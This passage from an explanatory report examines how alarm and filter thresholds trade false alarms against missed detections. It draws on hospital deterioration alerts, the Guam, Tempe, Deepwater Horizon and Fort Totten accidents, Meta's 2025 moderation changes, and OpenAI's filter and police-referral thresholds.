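RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that, during validation, a committee examined how often the alerts sounded and whether they identified the right patients. The committee adjusted for "oversensitivity" and set the most urgent alert at a score of 60.

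Urgent alerts went by text message to the hospital's rapid response team, which assesses patients at risk of an emergency. Each text included the main reason for the alert. The committee chose to contact this team instead of the patient's usual nurse or doctor to avoid delay and extra work. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the hospitals also reduced the number of alerts by suppressing repeats.

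Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the programme began (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The share of hospital stays in which someone activated the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. This supports the idea that a selective alert can help when it prompts a specific response.

The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed to the fall in deaths. It does not prove that the alerts caused the fall, although HIT Consultant says they did. The fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a drop of about 24% in the odds of death. The drop was 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so differences between the two groups probably explain some of the raw change.

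The way the study selected patients may also have affected the result. The score uses nursing assessments and vital signs, among other data. If training led staff to record these more often, more patients with milder illness might have reached the high-risk category. The death rate in that category would then fall even if the programme saved nobody. Risk adjustment may not fully correct for this.

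RWJBarnabas Health itself credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the medical record and automatic messages to the team. The programme also only partly changed the response, since the team was still not activated in more than 60% of high-risk stays. Some of those patients may have received help without a formal activation.

The study's most important gap for choosing a threshold is that it followed only high-risk patients. It cannot show how many patients with lower scores became seriously ill, or whether the adjustments for oversensitivity increased that number. Deaths among flagged patients could fall while the detector missed more of the patients who became seriously ill.

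### Stronger comparisons

Some studies of prediction alerts have better comparison groups. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four hospital units in New York. Software generated alerts for two groups of patients but sent them to staff, in real time, for only one group. Researchers could then compare the flagged patients in each group to study the effect of alerting staff. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

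A randomised trial described in NEJM Journal Watch gives more convincing evidence. It covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two healthcare systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units to use or not use an early warning system based on nurses' notes. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death per 250 patients. The trial counted deaths among all patients on the units, so the death rate with the system includes any deaths that followed a missed warning.

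A weaker study design can make alerts look better than they are. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. The researchers compared the 48% of flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 arrests) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). But these counts are small, and staff chose whom to reassess, possibly favoring patients who were easier to help. The study shows more clearly that staff did not reassess or treat more than half of the flagged patients within a day, which limits end-to-end recall however good the model is.

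These studies test whether an alert system helps, but none compares a high threshold with a low one. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) comes closest. It compared patients in four general medical units whose Epic Deterioration Index scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Their scores were almost the same, so the alert was probably the main difference in their care. Patients just above the threshold had fewer emergencies, which included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. At RWJBarnabas, by contrast, more calls to the team were a sign that the programme was working.

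This kind of comparison can show whether a threshold is too high. Under the cost rule, an alert at the best threshold should be only just worth raising. If patients just above the threshold clearly benefit, patients just below it probably would too, and the hospital should consider lowering the threshold if its staff can answer the extra alerts.

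## Accidents and missed defects after warnings were silenced or made less sensitive

Hospitals can rarely tie a death to one alarm setting, but accident investigators in transport and industry sometimes can. Recorders often show second by second what a vehicle or control room did, so investigators can work out what a warning would have done at its earlier setting. Official reports on four accidents describe warnings that people restricted, delayed, silenced or stopped noticing because of false or needless alarms. In all four, the investigators put most of the blame on other causes.

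### Guam, 1997

The low-altitude warning at Guam went to controllers, who could then warn the pilots. When the FAA installed it in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, FAA technicians developed new software in March 1993 that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left only a one-mile-wide ring covered, less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

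The Guam radar facility, where controllers believed many alerts were false, requested the change, and the FAA's regional office approved it. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that staff meant to use the new setting only until they found a better solution to the nuisance alarms. Nobody documented this agreement. The FAA's rules called for a short written report whenever someone blocked these warnings, but the agency could not later explain the specific reasons for the change. The software went into use in February 1995, and the temporary setting was still in place two and a half years later.

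The FAA had several chances to recognize the problem. Evaluators who visited in July 1995 recorded that the warning was blocked, but classed this as information requiring no action because the FAA had no policy on how the system should operate. In January 1996, the agency told the NTSB that it had finished reviewing the system's settings nationwide, and its records list Guam as reviewed. New software in April 1996 kept the same restriction. A second evaluation a year later did not mention the restriction.

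Earlier accidents had shown the danger of blocking alerts. In 1989 a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck four cables after descending inside a zone where the FAA had blocked alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones as small as possible, and in January 1994 the NTSB accepted the FAA's new guidance as an adequate response. That month, the FAA delivered the software that blocked nearly all of Guam's alerts.

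In 1996 a small plane crashed in woods in Maryland, killing three people. The altitude warning system had issued four alerts, but the controllers did not recall seeing or hearing any. An investigator found that someone had covered the radar room's only speaker for these alerts with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape. The FAA then ordered managers to remove anything that muffled the speakers and to brief controllers on the warnings, including the rules for blocking them. It briefed the staff at Guam on July 18, 1997, 19 days before the crash there.

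FAA staff and NTSB investigators simulated the warning system with its original settings, and it produced a visual and audible alert about 64 seconds before impact. The approach controller would have had to call the airport tower, which had no working radar display, and the tower would have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for this.

This assumes that the controller and crew would have responded. A second radar system in the same facility displayed a low-altitude warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, but the controller did not notice. The blocked warning would have been harder to miss because it had an audible alert, which the second system lacked. The aircraft's own ground-proximity system sounded a "sink rate" alert, and the first officer replied that the sink rate was okay. The NTSB calculated that the plane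 would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had started to climb 12 seconds before impact, when the ground-proximity system announced that they had reached their minimum altitude. A call from the tower might have persuaded the crew to climb when the automatic alerts did not, but the simulation could not test this.

The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, after adjusting the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or fewer than one an hour. There was therefore a usable setting between constant alarms and almost none.

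At 18 a day, the warning would have produced about 16,000 nuisance alarms between February 1995 and the crash. If it had prevented the crash, saving 228 lives would have easily justified those alarms. But this counts only the site where the crash happened. A fair estimate of the number of nuisance alarms per accident prevented would also include the alarms at the roughly 190 other US sites and any crashes that the warnings prevented there.

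After the crash, the FAA checked the system nationwide and found it working properly at all but two of 192 facilities. Test flights at 23 sites also revealed a previously unknown blocked area at Florence, South Carolina. At Aspen, Colorado, the FAA had taken the warning out of service because the mountains caused so many false alerts, but had told pilots. Guam's nearly total shutdown therefore seems to have been unusual.

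### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a software rule called action suppression, which delayed braking for one second when the system detected an emergency that required hard braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control.

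The company told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The risk was real, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
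| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 44.7 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Predicted a bicycle directly in the car's path and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
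| 0.02 | 39.0 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel |

The delay took up most of the remaining time, but removing it would not have been enough to trigger hard braking. The software braked hard only if it could avoid a collision completely within its braking limits, and by then it could not. Without the delay, the same software would have sounded the alert and begun to slow the vehicle gently one second earlier.

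A design that also braked to make a crash less severe could have lowered the impact speed. The recorded speeds suggest that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph instead of 39 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

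The system lost far more time before the one-second delay began. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had predicted her path three or four seconds before impact, the delay would have mattered much less.

Whether a delay is safe depends on how much time there is to respond. A hospital monitor that waits 15 seconds may still leave staff several minutes to help a patient whose oxygen is falling. In the Tempe crash, the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and its built-in delay took up one second of that.

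The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included the company's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight.

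The investigators did not include the one-second delay in their statement of probable cause. In separate findings, they criticised the software for withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and the company for turning off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The company later made Volvo's systems available again and changed its software to brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a crash.

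The Tempe crash is weaker evidence than the Guam crash that complaints lower detection, because the concern about false alarms came from the developers and the software failed mainly at recognising and tracking the pedestrian. But it also shows how two safeguards can each depend on the other. The software was designed to rely on the operator to act during the delay, while the operator had stopped watching because the car usually drove itself. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and describes her long distraction as typical of it.

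### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors still monitored for fire and gas, but the sound and light alarms were off, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). Williams said he had asked about the setting in 2009 and learned that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He believed that a fully working alarm would probably have sounded before the explosion.

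PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports that Williams told the panel he had repeatedly complained about the setting. He had an interest in the outcome because he was suing Transocean, the rig's owner. But Transocean did not dispute that a person had to sound the general alarm. According to Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), the company said this arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It said the bridge monitored hundreds of separate fire and gas alarms, all tested and in good condition, and that a person there sounded the general alarm only when conditions required it. The company also argued that too many false alarms can be a safety risk, according to Fox News' *rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill*.

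Konrad (2010), in *Critical Alarms*, drew on years of experience on ships to defend inhibiting alarms. He wrote that an inhibited alarm still sounds on the bridge, but the computer no longer takes the next step by itself, such as waking everyone aboard. He considered this good practice when enough people are on watch, because an automatic system can also do harm, such as shutting down a ship's engines in a storm or closing a watertight door on someone.

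The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) supports much of this account. By design, a person had to sound the general alarm, and several gas alarms reached the bridge. The rig's chief mechanic, who was in the engine control room, wrote that multiple gas alarms had gone off. The crew therefore had warnings before the second explosion, which struck the engine area.

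Other findings contradict Transocean. The Coast Guard concluded that some gas detectors were bypassed or not working at the time of the explosions. An audit seven months earlier found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. It also found that faults had disabled the fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin without the two drillers on duty knowing.

Relying on the crew to sound the general alarm also failed. The rig's emergency procedures required them to sound it after two gas detectors went off, and they did not. The Coast Guard suggests that visiting company executives may have distracted key staff. Konrad conceded that the speed of the event overwhelmed the people on watch and that an uninhibited system might have acted fast enough to help.

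An automatic general alarm could not have stopped the gas, but it might have helped people elsewhere on the rig reach safety sooner. It would probably have done less for those who died. They were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the rooms that held drilling mud, and the drilling crew already knew they were losing control of the well.

Shutting down the engines might have made more difference. Detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes sounded alarms on the bridge but did not automatically stop the engines or shut off the air. The crew had no training or procedures on when to do this themselves, and nobody did. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

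Caution about automatic shutdown was reasonable because the rig used engine power to stay above the well, and a power loss in 2008 had put its position at risk. In the cost rule, *F* was much higher for a false shutdown than for a false siren, so a shutdown needed stronger evidence. For example, the rig could have sounded a siren after one detector went off and stopped the engines only after several did. Instead, both responses depended on people who had very little time.

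The crew had also bypassed a system designed to cut electrical power if ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electronics technician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years and that the company's whole fleet did the same. The Coast Guard does not link the bypass to false alarms, so it is evidence that a safeguard was disabled, but not that nuisance alarms led the crew to disable it.

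The failure to control the well started the disaster. The Coast Guard lists several deficiencies that made it harder to prevent or limit the damage, including bypassed gas alarms and shutdown systems, poor maintenance and poor training. One of its admirals told Congress that these deficiencies may have added to the scale of the disaster, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told*.

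### Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's Metro detected trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels diverted the signal, so the system treated a section as empty if the signal reached the other end. On June 17, 2009, technicians replaced a part near Fort Totten station and increased the transmitter's power. A stray signal then began to register as the real one. For five days, the system missed nearly every train that crossed that section.

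On June 22 a train stopped entirely within that section. The control system treated the track as clear and sent the train behind a command to travel at 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the stopped train, but could not stop in time. She and eight other people died in the collision.

Software in the control centre could detect this kind of fault and would have set off alarms for these failures. But the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports that controllers received about 3,000 alarms a week for track sections that appeared empty when a train should have been there, and another 5,000 for sections that appeared occupied with no train nearby. That is about one alarm every 75 seconds. Around 100 of the network's 3,000 track sections caused most of the alarms.

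The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor because faulty sections produced so many of them, though nobody had raised the alarm threshold. If a controller did not respond to a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. The symbol on the screen could also return to normal without any action by a controller.

A second rule deleted a train from the display, without raising an alarm, when all its track sections had appeared empty for 30 seconds. The rule was meant to clear "ghost trains", which faulty track sections often created on the screen where no train existed. It deleted more than 1,000 ghosts a week. It would also delete a real train standing in a section that could not detect it, so it could hide the most dangerous kind of fault.

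The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision or warn either operator. Even an attentive controller might not have prevented it in the final moments. The displays were not designed to help controllers prevent a collision at the last moment, and it was unclear what the rules required controllers to do about these alarms.

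The alarms would have been more useful as a maintenance warning during the previous five days. A count of alarms by location should have revealed a section that suddenly failed under almost every train, even if no single alarm stood out. The authority already had software that searched past records for undetected trains. After the accident, it began running this software twice a day, had an engineer review each result within two hours, and started work on a version with fewer false alarms.

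Train operators had also become used to faults, and did not report the section because brief losses of their speed instructions were common. The NTSB found that managers had given faults in the control system low priority, and that this probably influenced how technicians, controllers and train operators responded.

The Fort Totten accident supports the case for fewer alarms. Repairing the 100 worst sections would have removed most of the alarms without making the system less sensitive to a new fault. The transit authority instead made the alarms easier to ignore, which left the faults unrepaired and did not help controllers identify a dangerous one.

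### Product inspection

Maintenance crews also missed a defect before the Fort Totten accident. To test a track section, technicians connect a wire between the rails to imitate a train's wheels. After the accident, investigators found that the faulty section detected the wire reliably at one end, intermittently at the other, and never in the middle. Crews had tested the section on the day they replaced the part and again the next day, but did not place the wire everywhere their procedures required. The NTSB concluded that a proper test would have revealed the fault.

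The authority had also developed a more thorough test after near-collisions in 2005, but had not adopted it across the network. The NTSB does not blame either lapse on complaints about false alarms. The lapses show that inspection can become less sensitive because people do less of it, even if the pass mark stays the same.

Factory inspectors face a more direct conflict, because rejecting a batch may stop production and lead a manager to ask why, while accepting a part slightly outside its limit keeps the line running. Quality engineers call accepting such a part flinching. It can result in too many parts recorded just inside the limit and too few just outside. Inspectors may also miss rare defects without any pressure from managers, because rare defects are harder to find, as the research on visual search showed.

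Camera inspection of products can become less strict in a similar way. On an electronics line, for example, software may compare each circuit board with a reference image and flag suspicious boards for a person to review. If most flagged boards turn out to be good, engineers may loosen the software's limits to save time, and the reviewer may start to pass boards after only a glance.

Suppose a factory makes 2,000 boards every day and one board in 10,000 has a dangerous fault. A machine that wrongly rejects 2% of good boards sends about 40 of them for review each day, while a dangerous board appears only once every five days on average. If looser limits cut the false rejects to 10 a day but lowered the share of dangerous boards the machine catches from 90% to 70%, staff would notice the lighter workload on the first day. The machine would also miss about 22 dangerous boards a year instead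 of 7, and many of those might not fail until months after a customer bought them.

These numbers are invented, and the looser limits could still be an improvement if they led reviewers to examine each rejected board more carefully. Showing that this kind of drift had caused harm would require a regulator's letter, recall notice or court record that linked complaints about false rejects to a change in the limits, and that change to a defect the old limits would have caught. None of the four accident reports provides such a link for a factory. The case for drift in product inspection is therefore based mainly on the incentives and the arithmetic, and is much weaker than the evidence from Guam.

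If a product that passed inspection is still in the warehouse, a factory can check for missed defects by measuring it again under the original limits, whereas an air traffic controller cannot go back and warn a plane.

### Disabled, less sensitive or ignored

The accidents involve three different problems, although people often call all of them alarm fatigue. At Guam, the FAA disabled the warning across almost the whole area, so its recall there was close to zero, and training controllers to respond faster could not have helped. Evaluators found the problem in 1995 by reading the settings, but no rule required them to act.

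In Tempe, the developers made the car's response less sensitive by delaying it. The car could still brake for a hazard it recognised early, but the delay weakened its response to sudden ones. Such a delay is harder to discover than a disabled warning because the system still works in ordinary tests. To find it, testers would have needed to try emergencies that left only a second or two to react.

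At Fort Totten, the software still detected the fault, but no one acted on its alarms anymore. Raising its recall would have helped little because controllers already had more alarms than they could use. On Deepwater Horizon, the general alarm's automatic trigger had been disabled, and the crew did not take the required steps when gas alarms reached the bridge.

Controllers at Guam and Fort Totten both had too many useless alarms, and reducing them was justified in both places. The adjustment the FAA made after the Guam crash, which left about 18 nuisance alarms a day, would have been a reasonable response to the original complaint. Blocking nearly every alert also ended the nuisance, and until the crash in August 1997, controllers had no accident from which to learn how the two changes differed.

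## Content moderation: fewer wrongful removals and what they miss

On a social network, a false alarm is the removal of a harmless post. These removals may hurt hundreds of thousands of users a day. Those users can complain to the company, the press and politicians, so the pressure to reduce false alarms can be much stronger than it was at Guam.

### Two thresholds and a queue

Social networks check posts with classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. A company can set two thresholds on this score. The software removes posts above the higher threshold, sends posts between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves posts below the lower one up unless someone reports them.

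Reviewers can check only a limited number of posts a day, so changing one threshold affects what happens at the other. Suppose that in one day a classifier gives 4,000 posts a score of at least 97%, of which 1% are harmless; 2,000 a score between 90% and 97%, of which 6% are harmless; and 6,000 a score between 60% and 90%, of which 25% are harmless. Reviewers have time for 5,000 posts, take the higher-scoring group first and make no mistakes.

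If the software removes every post it scores above 90%, it wrongly removes 160 harmless posts. Together, the software and the reviewers remove 9,590 harmful ones. If the company raises the removal threshold to 97%, wrongful removals fall to 40. But the 2,000 posts between 90% and 97% go to the reviewers instead, who then don't have time for 2,000 other posts they would have reviewed. The number of harmful posts removed falls to 8,090.

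In this invented example, the company avoids 120 wrongful removals but misses 1,500 more harmful posts. That would be worthwhile if a wrongful removal were more than 12.5 times as bad as a miss, which may be true for mild insults but not for death threats. The company could also hire enough reviewers to check another 2,000 posts a day, and then it would lose no detections.

### Appeals and reports

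The 120 people in the example would have had a reason to complain. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets people appeal most removals and publishes how much content they appeal and how much it restores. A harmful post that stays up enters the company's records only if someone sees it, recognises that it breaks a rule and reports it. Members of a private group who enjoy violent posts are unlikely to report them.

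Reports do reveal some misses. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, hears appeals from users who want a post removed as well as from those who want one restored. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April 2025, the board ordered Meta to remove three Facebook posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the UK riots of summer 2024. The board also found that Meta had been too slow to start its crisis measures, since all three posts were already up when Meta classed the UK as a high-risk location.

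A company can also change how many reports it receives. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal documents showing that two years earlier Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints. Facebook had also made reporting harder, which lowered the number of complaints. According to the newspaper, these changes made the company's software look more successful in its public statistics.

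The effect comes from how Facebook calculated its "proactive rate". It took the violating posts it had acted on and calculated the share it had found before anyone reported them. If software finds 90 such posts and reports lead to 10 more, the rate is 90%. If reporting becomes harder and leads to only 5, the rate rises to about 95%, although the software has found no more posts. The same documents included an internal estimate that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Facebook replied that this figure left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people.

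### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters took anything down. Zuckerberg said the tradeoff was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

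Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company then turned off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. For teenagers, it continued to automatically hide some less severe content, such as bullying.

Meta had good reason to reduce wrongful removals. It estimated that in December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, not counting large spam attacks, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would be at least 200,000 mistakes a day. Each one silences a person who broke no rule, and some cost people income. In one Oversight Board case, Meta had removed a drag artist's video because it contained a slur, although the artist was using the word about themselves, which the rules allow.

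Civil liberties groups welcomed this part of the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said automated flagging had caused many kinds of moderation mistakes and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Filters can therefore harm the groups they are supposed to protect. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued that automated systems will always produce false positives and that human review is essential.

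The design also fits the rule of setting a higher threshold for mild violations, because missing one does less harm. Relying on user reports makes some sense for bullying in particular, because the target often understands a remark that software classifies as harmless. But the higher thresholds may also let through severe violations, or users may not report the milder ones.

### What happened to wrongful removals

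Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it had calculated this figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

A company can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as much content, so precision, the share of removals that are correct, is more informative. Meta began publishing it later in 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The newest report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026.

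That is an improvement on the earlier estimate of 80% to 90%, but too small to explain a 75% fall in mistakes. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9% and Meta removed the same amount, mistakes would fall by only 40%. For mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta would also have to remove about 58% less. This estimate is rough because it mixes US and worldwide figures from different dates.

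According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million pieces to 17.2 million, while the figure for user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The increase in user reports offset less than 3% of the drop in automatic removals. Some of the lost removals would have been mistakes, but even if a fifth were, about 14 million would not have been. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, so an unknown share of those 14 million were posts it had decided to allow.

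Appeals could not have revealed a loss of this kind. Meta reported that the amount of content people appealed and the amount it later restored both fell in early 2025, but both would fall whether the filters became more accurate or simply acted on less content.

### What happened to harmful content

Meta does not publish recall for its filters. The closest measure it publishes is prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that were of material breaking a given rule. Meta reported that prevalence changed little for most rules after January 2025. The main exception was violent and graphic content, whose prevalence rose on Facebook.

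| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
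| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The newest figure is about three times the one from before the policy change, but the change did not cause the whole rise. A war or a filmed killing can fill people's feeds with violent images whatever the threshold. New labelling in the third quarter of 2025 also makes earlier figures hard to compare with later ones, and Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026.

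The filter settings affect how much violent material people see. The rows for the first half of 2025 are the clearest evidence, because Meta attributed part of one increase in prevalence and all of the next to its efforts to reduce mistakes. In the fourth quarter, prevalence fell by about a fifth after the company adjusted its automatic detection, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

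The change was much smaller for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed mainly to the new labelling. The newest report lists no notable change. But according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, this measure counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It would not count a cruel private joke about a classmate, for example. Such cases are also the hardest for software to detect, so the measure is weakest for the cases in which Meta depends most on user reports.

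Prevalence figures also depend on what the rules prohibit. If a company stops counting an insult as a violation, prevalence can stay flat while people see more insults. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the figures for early 2025 probably do not reflect what was happening on Meta's platforms, because the January changes also affected how the company assessed violations such as hate speech.

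The newest report also shows that nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement, while overall precision held at about 91%. The models seem to have worked like the better sensor in the first section's example. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) covers a report that Meta plans to send much more of its human review work to these models by the end of the year.

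### Outside assessments

The Oversight Board criticised Meta, saying it had announced the new policies hastily and had published nothing about any earlier assessment of their effect on human rights. The board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than others, especially those at war or in another crisis. People in such places may have less chance to report a post before it leads to violence. The board did not call for Meta to restore the old thresholds, and several of its decisions that day protected speech that many people find offensive.

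The most detailed outside measurement comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group. CCDH analysed about 8 million Facebook comments addressed to US lawmakers of both parties, according to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026). Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 in the six months after the change, and that violent threats quadrupled. According to Ynet, hate aimed at individuals rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900.

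The rise in threats is the most worrying part, because threats of murder are among the severe violations that Meta said it would still look for. Meta's own figures for "violent and graphic content" mostly cover gruesome images, so they would not show such a rise.

One weakness of the study is that CCDH classified the comments with software that was roughly 79% accurate. That figure probably describes a smaller test set. It can't apply to all the comments, because an error rate of 21% would then mean about 1.7 million errors, many times the number of comments CCDH counted as abusive. A steady error rate would not by itself triple the count, but the comparison also spans a change of president, which may have brought more angry people to politicians' pages. Without a similar platform that kept its old thresholds, the effect of the filters is hard to separate from that of politics.

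Other groups have reported harm. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) studied 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and urged Meta to reconsider, arguing that harassment too often drives ordinary users away. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, and reports that vulnerable users had begun to censor themselves. The survey took place after the change, so it can't provide a before-and-after comparison. Meta denies that its policies caused a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

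If harassment makes people stop posting, missed detections reduce speech too. Unlike a removal, which the user can appeal, a decision not to post leaves no record.

Meta's change is one of the best-documented cases of a company raising its thresholds because of complaints about false alarms. Wrongful removals fell, and Meta reported that people saw more violent content as a result. The evidence does not show whether the trade-off was worthwhile, partly because nobody outside the company knows how many of the missed posts were serious.

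### Filters on AI systems

AI companies also run classifiers on what people type into chatbots and on the replies. When a false alarm makes the system refuse a harmless request, the user notices immediately, but a user who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it.

There is some evidence that this feedback has loosened restrictions. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Altman linked the change to the burden on harmless users, but he was writing about what the chatbot would discuss and gave no threshold for any filter. AI companies seldom publish such thresholds or the number of harmful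 requests their filters miss, so it isn't possible to say how common this kind of loosening was in 2025 and 2026.

### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI has a further threshold for telling the police about a user. Software flags conversations that may involve violence, and a small team reviews them. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the company contacts the police if the team finds an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

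In June 2025 the software flagged an account belonging to an 18-year-old in British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Canadian police say the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Altman later apologised that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW.

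O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that the rule then required. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

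The letter dates the new criteria to "several months ago", which would mean OpenAI lowered its threshold before the shooting. The company did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

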